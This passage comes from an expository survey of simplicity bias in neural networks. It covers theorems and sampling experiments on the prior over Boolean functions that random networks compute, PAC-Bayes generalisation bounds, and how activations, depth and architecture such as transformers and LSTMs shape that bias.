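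An adversary who chooses which bits to flip needs far fewer. Suppose the output on the original string is z standard deviations from zero. A string h flips away has the other label with probability of roughly exp(−z²n / 8F′(1)h). When h is near √n, there are about exp(½ h ln n) such strings. Exceptions start to appear where the two exponents cancel, at h = (z/2)√(n / F′(1) ln n). Averaging over z gives the theorem's figure for the distance to the nearest string with a different label:

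√(n / (2π F′(1) ln n)) ≥ √(n / (2π ln n))

For a random network with 1,000-bit inputs, changing the label takes about 5 well-chosen bit flips, or roughly 330 random ones. A function chosen uniformly at random usually changes its label after a single well-chosen flip, and after two random flips on average.

The theorems are about robustness, which overlaps only partly with having a short program. De Palma and colleagues take robust functions to have low Kolmogorov complexity, but point out that functions with low complexity are not always robust. The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, has a very short program, but flipping any one input bit changes its output. By their argument, the probability that a random network computes parity is exponentially small in n. A wide ReLU network is therefore strongly biased against some simple functions, and one would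 expect it to need a lot of data to learn them.

These results differ from networks used in practice mainly in assuming infinite width. The simulations agreed with the Gaussian approximation from about n = 100 upwards, so this assumption may not be a serious problem for the shallow networks tested. The choice of activation (the non-linear function each unit applies) matters more. With tanh, an S-shaped activation, F′(1) can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The distance still grows like √(n/ln n) as n increases, but it can be tiny for a deep network and a realistic n.

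### How many inputs get the label 1

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves an exact result that does not require infinite width. The result is for a perceptron, a single unit like the one in the opening example, with n inputs and no bias term. Let T be the number of the 2ⁿ possible inputs that the perceptron labels 1. If the distribution of the weights stays the same when any weight changes sign, as with zero-mean Gaussian weights, then every value of T from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability exactly 2⁻ⁿ.

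The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. All 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely, so it is enough to show that each gives a different T. Replacing xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ wherever the weight is negative turns the weighted sum into the total size of some subset of the weights minus the total size of the negative weights. Each subset corresponds to exactly one input, so T is the number of subsets whose total size exceeds that of the negative weights. If the weights are continuous, ties between subsets have probability zero, so each possible set of negative weights has a different rank by total size and therefore a different T. For example, with two weights of sizes 2 and 1, the sign patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give T = 3, 2, 1 and 0.

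With seven input bits, each possible value of T, the number of inputs a perceptron maps to 1, has total probability 1/128. Only constant 0 has T = 0, so its probability is 1/128, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ if all Boolean functions were equally likely. In that uniform case, T would lie between 47 and 81 more than 99% of the time. Only seven perceptron functions have T = 1, whereas many have T near 64, so a function with very few 1s is on average much more probable than one with an even split. This result proves that a bias exists, which the coding-theorem argument does not.

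Mingard, Skalse and colleagues call it a bias towards low entropy. The entropy of a function here is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p = T/2ⁿ is the fraction of inputs labelled 1. It is 0 when all inputs have the same label and 1 when the labels split evenly. Functions with low entropy are fairly simple, because one can describe them by listing their exceptions. The paper shows that a formula with fewer than 2nT logical connectives is enough. However, a function with high entropy can also be simple. The table 0101… has the maximum entropy of 1, although the function only copies the last bit of its input. A bias towards low entropy alone would not help a network learn this function, or any other whose labels split evenly. In samples of perceptrons with T = 64, simple tables such as 0101… were more probable than others, but this further bias depends on the shape of the weight distribution,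 and the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem covers only perceptrons, which are linear, unlike the networks used in practice. A perceptron can compute fewer than 2⁴⁹ of the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven inputs, so most complicated functions are impossible for it. For deeper networks, the same paper proves that each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy, whatever the inputs are, but this proof assumes infinite width.

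In the Gaussian limit, each ReLU layer brings the outputs on different inputs closer together, as the inequality F(t) ≥ t implies. For two inputs with zero overlap and a network without biases, the standard formula for the ReLU kernel gives a 50% probability that both get the same label if there is no hidden layer, 60% with one, 66% with two and 84% with ten. If pairs of inputs get the same label more often, the labels must be more lopsided overall.

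Depth has a similar effect in narrow networks. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, considers a ReLU network of fixed width with random weights and no biases. In every layer there is some chance that all units output 0, in which case every later layer outputs 0 too. The probability that the network computes a constant function therefore approaches 1 as layers are added. Practical networks have to stay far from this limit, because a constant function cannot distinguish any two inputs.

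### Activations that remove the bias

The results on added layers rely on ReLU. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) shows that other activations can make the bias arbitrarily weak. The paper also considers infinitely wide networks with inputs of −1 or 1, and splits each function into parts of increasing complexity. Any function of such inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs. For instance, the majority vote of three inputs is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, and corresponds to frequency in ordinary Fourier analysis. A constant has degree 0, and parity, the product of all the inputs, has the highest degree.

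The output of a wide random network, before its sign is taken, is a sum of these products with independent Gaussian coefficients. Yang and Salman prove that the variance of each coefficient depends only on the degree k of its product. These variances are the eigenvalues μₖ of the kernel. For seven inputs, eight eigenvalues therefore describe the whole prior, and the bias can be seen directly from them. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers and weight and bias variances of 2, the constant part accounts for more than 80% of the variance. Most random draws of such a network are close to constant, which explains why a few functions appear so often.

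With the activation erf, another S-shaped function, and no biases, the network computes an odd function, meaning that flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the output. Its expansion therefore has no even-degree terms. At small weight variance, most of the function's variance is in the linear terms. Larger weight variance spreads it more evenly over the odd degrees, and with a weight variance of 4 and 32 layers, all odd degrees have equal eigenvalues. Taking the sign of the output then gives every odd function the same probability, and for seven inputs there are 2⁶⁴ such functions. A learner with this prior could infer the label of the opposite input from one label, but would be at chance on all other unseen inputs.

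The difference comes from the slope F′(1). When it exceeds 1, each layer pushes nearby inputs further apart, and after enough layers two inputs that differ in a single bit have almost unrelated outputs. Physicists call this regime chaotic. Mingard, Rees and colleagues report a proof that the prior over functions is uniform in the chaotic limit, and note that people do not typically train networks with these settings.

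Yang and Salman do find a weak bias that holds for every fully connected network in this limit:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

Among products of even degree, or among those of odd degree, a more complex product never has a larger expected coefficient than a simpler one. But a typical draw need not be simple, because the eigenvalues can all be equal, as in the deep erf network, and there are more products of intermediate degree. With seven inputs and equal odd eigenvalues, for example, the 35 products of degree 3 have 55% of the variance and the seven linear ones have only 11%.

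The spectral view also suggests how gradient descent changes the simplicity bias. In the infinite-width limit, training only the last layer corresponds to inference with the prior's kernel. Training all the layers corresponds to inference with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a change to the parameters affects the outputs on two inputs. Yang and Salman find that the tangent kernel generally puts a larger share of its variance on high-degree polynomials than the prior's kernel does. Full training in this setting is therefore less biased towards simple functions than the prior. When they trained many networks on polynomials of known degree, training all the layers did better than training only the last, except when the target was constant.

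These calculations assume infinite width and inputs spread uniformly over all bit strings. In high dimensions, the leading eigenvalues are nearly the same for Gaussian inputs and for points on a sphere, but photographs have much more structure than any of these inputs.

### From prior probability to test error

So far the networks have seen no data. The PAC-Bayes bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use concerns the random networks that fit a training set. It is called "realisable" because it assumes that some function in the prior labels every example correctly. Write P(U) for the total prior probability of the functions that fit all m examples, which was P(S) in the earlier notation. As before, ε is the expected error of a draw from the posterior, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

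−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Suppose m = 1,000, P(U) = e⁻²⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05. The two logarithms are 200 and ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6, so the right-hand side is 210.6/999 ≈ 0.211, and ε is at most 1 − e^(−0.211) ≈ 0.19. Only about one random network in 10⁸⁷ fits the data, but those that do classify at least 81% of new inputs correctly on average. Under the uniform measure, the bound on ε would be 0.51.

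Such a rare event can still provide a guarantee because its probability, P(U), is a product of 1,000 factors, each the probability that a random network fitting all the earlier examples also gets the next one right. If the product is e⁻²⁰⁰, the factors have a geometric mean of e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, so a random network that fits the examples seen so far has predicted the next label correctly about 82% of the time. The bound extends this accuracy to new examples, with a small allowance for luck.

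The bound does not require infinite width or a particular architecture. It assumes that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the learner samples from the posterior, which SGD may not do. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate P(U) from the Gaussian-process limit, because a probability as small as e⁻²⁰⁰ can't be measured by sampling networks.

The theorem does not guarantee that P(U) is large. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the prior, so the explanation still depends on an assumption about the learning problem. Determining when P(U) is large requires some knowledge of the target function. Berchenko and a group led by Gon Buzaglo both approach this problem by asking how often a random draw computes the target exactly.

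Berchenko proves this for random AND/OR trees, not for neural networks. These trees represent Boolean formulas. Each internal node is AND or OR, and each leaf is an input variable or its negation. Let L be the smallest number of internal nodes a tree needs to compute the target. By an earlier theorem on random formulas, a large random tree over n variables computes the target with probability at least ¼(1/8n)ᴸ. Guess and Check therefore needs at most about 4(8n)ᴸ draws on average. A tree that agrees with the target on at most a fraction q of all inputs fits s random examples with probability at most qˢ. The chance of accepting such a tree is thus at most of the order of (8n)ᴸqˢ, which is small once s is well above L ln(8n)/ln(1/q). The number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the target and does not depend on the size of the random tree.

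For black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million examples, Berchenko estimates, ignoring constants, that the target may need on the order of 350,000 gates. With the constants included, the proof allows about 79,000 gates if any accuracy above 50% is enough, and about 12,000 for 90% accuracy. The proof also requires the examples to be uniformly random bit strings, which look like television static.

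Berchenko argues that, for wide neural networks, gradient descent and Guess and Check lead to the same kind of Gaussian process conditioned on the training data. The argument supports little more than this similarity in kind. Gradient descent on all the layers and sampling from the posterior generally give different processes, as Yang and Salman's two kernels show, and these processes can differ in how well they generalise.

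### Narrow teachers

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, carry out the argument for neural networks. They suppose that some network, the teacher, produces all the correct labels. The network drawn at random is the student. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the teacher's function. Then N examples suffice for a student accepted by Guess and Check to have error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and the draw, if

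N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

The reasoning is close to Berchenko's. After about 1/p draws, the student will have hit the teacher's function, which fits any training set, so the procedure chooses among roughly 1/p candidates drawn independently of the data. A candidate with error above ε fits N examples with probability at most e^(−εN), and the formula makes N large enough for all the bad candidates to fail. This bound covers a single accepted network, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over the posterior. With enough data, networks that generalise badly can therefore make up only a small share of the fitting volume, and that share shrinks exponentially with N. This amounts to a proof of the volume hypothesis whenever a suitable teacher exists.

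A suitable teacher is narrow, with far fewer units per layer than the student. The theorem assumes each weight takes one of Q equally likely values, including 0. Consider a student with d₀ inputs, one hidden layer of d₁ units and no biases, and a teacher with only d* hidden units. The student computes the teacher's function if d* of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the others are 0. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything, so only d₀d* + d₁ weights are fixed, and p is at least Q to the power −(d₀d* + d₁).

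For example, suppose the student has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the teacher has 5 hidden units, and each weight has 4 possible values. The student has 101,000 weights, but copying the teacher fixes only 1,500 of them. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 21,000 examples are enough. A bound that counted all the student's possible weight settings would require 1.4 million. Fewer examples are enough because the other 99,500 weights are redundant and can take any value without affecting the function.

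In deeper networks, the required number of examples grows faster with the student's width, because a copied unit must also have zero weights on all the surplus units below it. Adding a scale factor to every unit, as batch normalisation does in practice, largely removes this extra growth, because setting one scale factor to zero switches off a whole unit.

Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how narrow the teacher would have to be for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the theorem to guarantee the 25% error that ResNet50, a standard network, achieves there, the teacher could have only 5% of ResNet50's channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters in all. It would also have to label every image correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues say they cannot check whether such a teacher exists, and it seems unlikely, since the full-sized network gets a quarter of the test images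 wrong. They extend the theorem to imperfect teachers, but the number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

The assumption of coarse weights is also unrealistic. Each zero weight that switches off a surplus unit has probability 1/Q, so the bound is 16 times worse with 32-bit weights than with 2-bit ones. A version for continuous weights covers two-layer networks and requires every training example to be at least a minimum angle from the points where the teacher's units change their behaviour. For Gaussian inputs, Buzaglo and colleagues found that this angle is close to the limits of numerical precision, so the continuous bound is no better than the one for discrete weights.

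Pakman and colleagues read both papers as evidence that large volumes of well-generalising networks are a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. They argue that whether a network generalises well depends on the target, while the prior is fixed before any target is chosen. This seems right, and it fits the formula for N, where the prior enters only through p, the probability it assigns to one particular target.

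### Where Guess and Check provably fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study a model simple enough for a direct comparison with gradient descent. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries, when there are fewer measurements than entries. This is possible only if the matrix has some regularity, which here is low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, all its columns are multiples of a single column. The learner's guess is a product of d matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, optionally with an activation applied between them. The inner dimension k corresponds to a network's width and d to its depth. The test error is the error on measurements unrelated (orthogonal) to the training ones.

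For activations with σ(−a) = −σ(a), which include tanh and no activation, Alexander and colleagues prove that as the width k grows, the probability that Guess and Check has a small test error after fitting the training data converges to the probability before seeing any data, so fitting the data stops helping. With Gaussian weights, the gap between the two probabilities is of order 1/√k. This happens because the entries of W become independent Gaussians in a wide product, so the training measurements carry no information about the other measurements, much as under the uniform measure.

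Gradient descent succeeds in some of the same cases. For two matrices without an activation, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from a very small random initialization recovers the unknown matrix, with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. The theorem requires measurements that roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, which random measurements usually do. Alexander and colleagues believe this contrast is the first formal proof that Guess and Check can do worse than gradient descent. Since the prior has no preference for low rank, the preference must come from gradient descent and its small initialization.

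Depth has the opposite effect. If the unknown matrix has rank one, there is no activation function, and the random weights are rescaled so that their product has norm 1, the probability that Guess and Check fails to generalise is only of order 1/d. This is because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so the prior favours matrices like the unknown one. The theorem does not cover unknown matrices of higher rank, for which a bias towards rank one would presumably hurt generalisation.

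In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, Guess and Check did worse as networks got wider and better as they got deeper, while gradient descent did well throughout for the activations the theory covers. The width result also appeared with leaky ReLU, which the theorem excludes.

In the proof, each column of W is the output of a network on an input that has zero overlap with every other input, so the result does not show that width ruins the prior of neural networks in general. With an activation such as tanh, outputs on such inputs are uncorrelated at every layer, so the kernel records no similarity between them. De Palma and colleagues study inputs that differ in a few bits, whose outputs stay strongly correlated at any width. The result is also consistent with that of Buzaglo and colleagues, whose required N rises with the student's width and eventually exceeds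 any fixed amount of data. Alexander and colleagues list further limits of their own results. The constants are unspecified, so the theorems apply only at sufficiently large width or depth. The width theorem holds the permitted training error fixed as k grows, so a stricter fit might still restore generalisation. Only the depth theorem rescales the weights, so the two theorems do not compare width and depth under the same prior.

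## Experiments that sample untrained networks

The theorems above cover infinitely wide layers, coarse weights or single units. Researchers estimate P(f) for an ordinary network by drawing its parameters at random many times and counting how often each function appears.

### Counting functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a network small enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. It has seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one Boolean output, so each draw of the parameters gives one of 2¹²⁸ truth tables. They checked that the network can express almost all of these. They drew the parameters from Gaussian distributions and from uniform distributions over a hypercube, at several variances. They took 10¹⁰ draws from one distribution and 10⁷ from each of the others.

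Many tables came up many times in the 10¹⁰ draws, and their estimated probabilities varied by as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. If every table were equally probable, the chance of seeing any table twice would be less than one in 10¹⁸. The repeats are therefore enough to reject the uniform measure, without relying on any measure of complexity.

Valle Pérez and colleagues then ranked the functions from most to least frequent. The curve followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

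P(r) = 1 / (r ln N_O), with N_O = 2¹²⁸

The formula has no adjustable parameters, and changing the distribution of the weights barely changed the curve. Since ln N_O is about 88.7, the formula predicts a probability of about 1.1% for the top function and about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ for the last one, which gives the paper's range of 39 orders of magnitude. With 10¹⁰ draws, functions beyond rank 1.1 × 10⁸ should appear less than once each on average, so the data cover about eight orders of magnitude and the other 30 or so are extrapolated. By the same formula, the functions up to that rank together have only about a fifth of the total probability.

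If Zipf's law holds at every rank, each doubling of the rank adds the same total probability, about 1/128. This resembles the toy model with slope 1, where P(K) is flat. Half of all draws would fall outside the 2⁶⁴ most probable functions, so a typical sampled function would not be especially simple.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested for simplicity directly by plotting each function's probability against its Lempel-Ziv complexity for 10⁸ draws. They left out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸ even if the true probability is far smaller. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, as the coding-theorem bound predicts.

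The experiments also varied the depth, with 10⁶ draws for each network. Networks with two hidden layers produced more complex functions than a perceptron, which has none, most likely because a perceptron cannot express them. Networks with five and eight hidden layers shifted back towards simple functions, in line with the theorem on added ReLU layers.

### Measuring the complexity of a function

Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that probability fell with complexity when they used other measures of complexity. These measures do not always agree, as two functions of four bits illustrate. One copies the last bit, and the other (parity) outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd. With the inputs in counting order, their output tables are 0101010101010101 and 0110100110010110.

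The Lempel-Ziv algorithm cuts the first table into three words and the second into seven:

- Copy: 0 | 1 | 01010101010101
- Parity: 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1100 | 1011 | 0

Reading the strings backwards gives the same word counts. Multiplying these by log₂ 16 = 4 gives complexities of 12 and 28. No string of 16 bits has more than eight words, so the score can't exceed 32. Parity's score of 28 is therefore close to the maximum, although a very short program computes parity. The algorithm finds repeated blocks but misses rules that do not produce long repeats.

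Other measures use the function itself, without first writing it as a string:

- **Expression size** counts the operations in the shortest formula of a fixed type, usually an OR of several ANDs. Parity needs eight ANDed terms of four inputs each, so it takes 31 ANDs and ORs even without counting negations. If the formula could use XOR, three operations would be enough.
- **Average sensitivity**, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is the fraction of single-bit flips that change the output. It is about 1/2 for a function chosen uniformly at random.
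- **Critical sample ratio** is the fraction of inputs that have at least one close neighbour with a different output. For bit strings, a close neighbour differs in one bit.
- **Fourier content** shows how much of the function consists of rapidly varying parts. For Boolean functions, the relevant quantity is the degree of the products described earlier.

| Measure | Copy of the last bit | Parity |
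|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 12 | 28 |
| ANDs and ORs in the shortest expression | 0 | 31 |
| Average sensitivity | 1/4 | 1 |
| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Fourier degree | 1 | 4 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 |

The two functions have the same critical sample ratio, because in both, every input has a neighbour with a different output. They also have the same entropy, because both output 1 on half of the inputs.

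A newer measure applies to networks with continuous inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, move in a straight line from one data point to another and record the network's output along the way. They fit the record with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, c₀T₀ + c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + …, where T₀ = 1, T₁ = x, T₂ = 2x² − 1 and each Tₖ has degree k. The position x runs from −1 to 1 along the path. The "effective degree" is

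ED = Σ k|cₖ|

averaged over many pairs of data points. An output that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 is ½T₀ + ½T₁, which has effective degree ½. An output that rises to 1 in the middle and returns to 0 can be 1 − x² = ½T₀ − ½T₂, which has effective degree 1.

A function could look simpler along a straight path than it is. For functions that are exactly polynomials, though, the ordinary degree along the path, averaged over enough random paths, provably ranks a higher-degree polynomial above a lower-degree one. The experiments used trained networks. Across 27 training configurations of a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy than the size of the weights or the sharpness of the loss did. Measurements on random networks would be needed to show whether P(f) also falls with effective degree.

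### Labellings of photographs

Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10. They sampled its parameters 250 times, and each sample sorted the images into two classes. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, too many to estimate probabilities by counting, so they calculated the probability of each sampled labelling from the Gaussian-process approximation. They checked this approximation with a fully connected network on ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, where the labelling frequencies across 10⁷ sampled networks agreed closely with the Gaussian-process probabilities.

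The more probable labellings had lower critical sample ratios. This measure suits photographs better than one based on compressing the string of labels, because it describes how the network behaves near the given images. The network itself produced all 250 labellings, so the plot can't show how probable the correct labels are.

In a separate calculation in the same paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues started with correct labels for 10,000 images at a time, labelling the first five classes 0 and the other five 1. They then replaced a growing share of these labels with random ones. The probability that a random network fits all the labels, P(U), fell by many orders of magnitude as the share of random labels grew.

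One can recover the approximate size of P(U) for the correct labels by inverting the PAC-Bayes bounds that they report, taking δ = 0.05:

| Images and network | Bound on error | P(U) relative to the uniform measure | Test error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 13.4% | about 10²⁴⁰⁰ times higher | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 48.5% | about 10¹³⁰ times higher | 32.0% |
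| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 51.8% | about 10¹⁵⁰ times lower | 34.1% |

The factor of 10¹³⁰ is spread over 10,000 labels, so it corresponds to a geometric mean probability of only about 0.515 per label, compared with 0.5 for coin flips. For the fully connected network, the correct labels were less probable than under the uniform measure. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a low P(U) does not rule out good generalisation. The figures also depend on the approximations and on the variances chosen for the weights and biases. Even so, they suggest that this prior suits handwritten digits much better than photographs, and that a bias towards simple functions is not necessarily a bias towards the correct ones.

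### Which design choices keep the bias

The networks described so far all use ReLU. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared random networks of many other designs. Each network had two continuous inputs between −1 and 1 and one continuous output. Evaluating the network on a regular grid of inputs gives a greyscale image, which is smooth for a simple function and looks like noise for a complex one.

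The main measure is the average frequency in the image's Fourier transform, Σ k f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k), where f̃(k) is the strength of frequency k. A similar average over polynomials and a Lempel-Ziv measure gave closely correlated results.

| Design choice | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight scale |
| GELU, Swish, SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
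| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Width, size of the biases | None |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's values to mean 0 and variance 1) | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Residual connections (adding each layer's input to its output) | Keep complexity near its lowest at any depth |
| Gating (multiplying internal values by one another) | Raises complexity with depth and weight scale, even with ReLU |

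ReLU is insensitive to weight scale because, in a network without biases, multiplying the weights by a positive constant only multiplies the output by a constant and leaves its frequencies unchanged. A tanh unit with large weights behaves almost like a step function, and stacking such units produces increasingly fine patterns. This matches Yang and Salman's result for erf. Residual connections let values bypass the activation functions, so depth adds less complexity.

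Almost every random ReLU network was simple by these measures. This result is stronger than simplicity bias, which allows most draws to be complex as long as each individual complex function is rare. The seven-bit network would be such a case if Zipf's law holds. The inputs may explain part of the difference, since neighbouring points on a fine grid are nearly identical, while flipping one of seven bits changes the input a lot.

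Teney and colleagues also built an architecture without this bias. It sums a fixed set of sine waves, and its parameters are their strengths and phases. Random parameters give every frequency the same expected strength, so the images look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this architecture, but Teney and colleagues report that it is practically useless.

They conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. On their account, the architecture sets a preferred level of complexity, and popular components happen to set it low. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also attributes the bias to particular design choices, especially activation functions. This limits the claim that the parameter-function map favours simple functions, although it matters less for networks in common use, most of which have several components that keep complexity low.

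### Transformers and recurrent networks

In the transformer, the architecture of most large language models, attention layers multiply internal values together, which should raise complexity, while GELU units, layer normalisation and residual connections should lower it. Teney and colleagues tested the combined effect by sampling text from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. They gave each copy one random token (a word or part of a word) and had it generate 100 more, always choosing the most probable one. Across 1,000 sequences for each design, the standard model produced fairly compressible text. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while replacing it with SELU, tanh or sine made them more complex.

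This is only indirect evidence about P(f), because the experiment measures one output sequence per network, and each generated token becomes part of the next input. A network that starts to repeat itself may therefore keep repeating.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared the functions computed by transformers with those computed by recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs. Recurrent networks read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. Each network in the study classified bit strings, usually of length 20. The researchers sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks for each combination of settings and estimated each network's average sensitivity from 10,000 random strings.

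Transformers had much lower sensitivity than LSTMs when all parameters were drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, or from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10. Both were below the value of about 1/2 expected for a function chosen uniformly at random. With Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that uses much smaller weights, both had low sensitivity, and transformers were only somewhat lower. The large difference between the architectures therefore comes from weights that practitioners would not normally start with.

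With uniform sampling, more layers made both architectures more sensitive, though transformers with 12 layers were still much less sensitive than recurrent networks with one. Wider transformers and longer strings gave lower sensitivity, while LSTMs stayed quite sensitive even at length 200. Bhattamishra and colleagues do not claim to know why transformers have the stronger bias. They observed that their random transformers behave much like hard-attention transformers, in which each position attends only to its best match. Hard-attention transformers can compute only functions of low average sensitivity.

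They also searched for parity on strings of five bits. There are 2³² functions of five bits, so a uniform draw has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being parity. Among 10 million small LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed it, which makes parity more than 140,000 times as probable as under the uniform measure. A recurrent network can compute parity by storing a single bit and flipping it at every 1, so the function is simple for that architecture even though it has the highest possible sensitivity. None of 10 million transformers computed parity. A uniform sample of that size would probably miss it too, so the result shows only that transformers lack the LSTM's strong bias toward parity.

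Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) explain part of the transformer's bias in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They count the strings whose classification stays the same no matter which single bit is flipped. Attention averages over all N positions of a string, so one bit has an influence of order 1/N on the final output. Layer normalisation can amplify this small difference because it divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the values in the layer and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero.

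If ε is positive, the amplification has a fixed limit. Kövér and colleagues require the output to clear a fixed margin for each class, and under that rule a transformer with given parameters can recognise only constant functions once the strings are long enough. If ε is zero, they prove that with probability 1 a random transformer of width D with L layers has at least

N^((D − 1)/2L − 5)

such insensitive strings for all sufficiently large N. With D = 65 and L = 4, this is N³. Parity has no insensitive strings, so random transformers almost surely fail to compute it on long inputs.

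The same theorem excludes the function that copies the first bit, although only one in N single-bit flips changes its output. Low average sensitivity is therefore not enough to make a function probable for a transformer. However, the theorem concerns very long inputs, and Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths.

On long inputs, a random transformer has at least one insensitive string with probability 1, compared with about 63% for a uniformly random Boolean function. The difference in the number of such strings is larger, since a uniformly random function has one on average. These comparisons address whether the result only reflects how common insensitive functions are among all Boolean functions. In experiments with four kinds of initialisation, the sensitivities of random transformers clustered even more heavily near zero than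 the theorem requires.

### How much is due to constant functions

Constant functions are the simplest by every measure, so a prior that mostly favoured them would show a simplicity bias without helping a network learn anything else. Functions with nearly all outputs the same can also appear simple just because of that imbalance. If 10% of a function's outputs are 1s, placed at random, flipping a single input bit changes the output only 18% of the time on average. Unequal numbers of 0s and 1s could therefore fully explain a sensitivity well below the 1/2 expected of a balanced random function. Comparing each network's function with a shuffled copy of its truth table, which keeps the same number of 1s, would separate the effect of this imbalance from that of how the outputs are arranged.

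The objection is strongest for transformers on long inputs, where the theorem for positive ε leaves only constant functions. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) similarly found that, across many random sequences, the largest internal value in each layer of untrained transformers consistently tended to occur at particular positions, so part of their behaviour hardly depends on the input.

Constant functions cannot account for all of the seven-bit network's bias, because the Zipf formula gives the two most probable functions less than 2% of the probability combined. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues compared perceptron functions with a fixed number of 1s among their 128 outputs. The most probable functions with 64 ones were more probable than the most probable functions with 47. A bias toward lopsided tables alone would produce the opposite order, but an even split allows very simple tables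 such as 0101…. Both groups were still far less probable than the most probable functions overall, so the preference for lopsided tables is the larger effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues reply with an experiment on trained networks, in which test error still rose with the target's complexity when every target had equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

*Neural Redshift* is the least vulnerable to this objection. Its Fourier measure leaves out frequency zero, so adding a constant to a network's output does not change the score. The low scores of ReLU networks therefore reflect the shape of the variation in their outputs.

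### The order of the inputs

Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which we list the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that a simple order, such as counting order, has a negligible effect. This is true of Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can convert one simple order into another, but it need not be true of Lempel-Ziv complexity. Suppose we list the four-bit inputs in counting order, but replace the last bit of each with the parity of all four. Every input still appears once. The function that copies the last bit now has the table 0110100110010110, and parity has the table 0101010101010101, so the two functions have swapped their Lempel-Ziv scores of 12 and 28.

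Expression size, sensitivity and the critical sample ratio don't depend on the order in which the inputs are listed. They do depend on how bits encode the inputs, but the network receives those same bits. Probability also fell as these measures increased, so the choice of order cannot have created the bias. It could still change the fitted slope or the complexity score of an individual function such as parity.

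### Functions on a small set of inputs

The truth table for seven-bit inputs includes every possible input, but a labelling of photographs covers only the chosen images. A network that labels 1,000 photographs in a simple way may therefore label others erratically. Adding images can lower the probability of a labelling but never raise it, so probabilities for different sets of images are not directly comparable.

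Valle Pérez and colleagues reply by citing the convolutional network and the generality of the coding-theorem argument. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues report that their results on lopsided functions also seem to hold for MNIST and CIFAR images and for convolutional networks. Neither reply covers inputs unlike those in the sample. This matters little for predicting accuracy on test images from the same source, since those images can be included in the sample, but much more for claims about how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations.

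## Experiments that weaken the bias and then train

Common architectures with randomly drawn parameters favour simple functions, and the same architectures generalise well after training. These two facts could be unrelated, because the networks have much else in common, including how people train them, that might explain their accuracy. Testing whether the prior matters requires changing it, keeping the rest of the set-up fixed and seeing whether the test error changes.

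Mingard, Rees and colleagues see the lack of such a test as the weakness of the earlier work, some of which two of them co-wrote. They used tanh networks because the P(f) of a ReLU network barely changes with the spread of its initial weights.

### Turning the bias down

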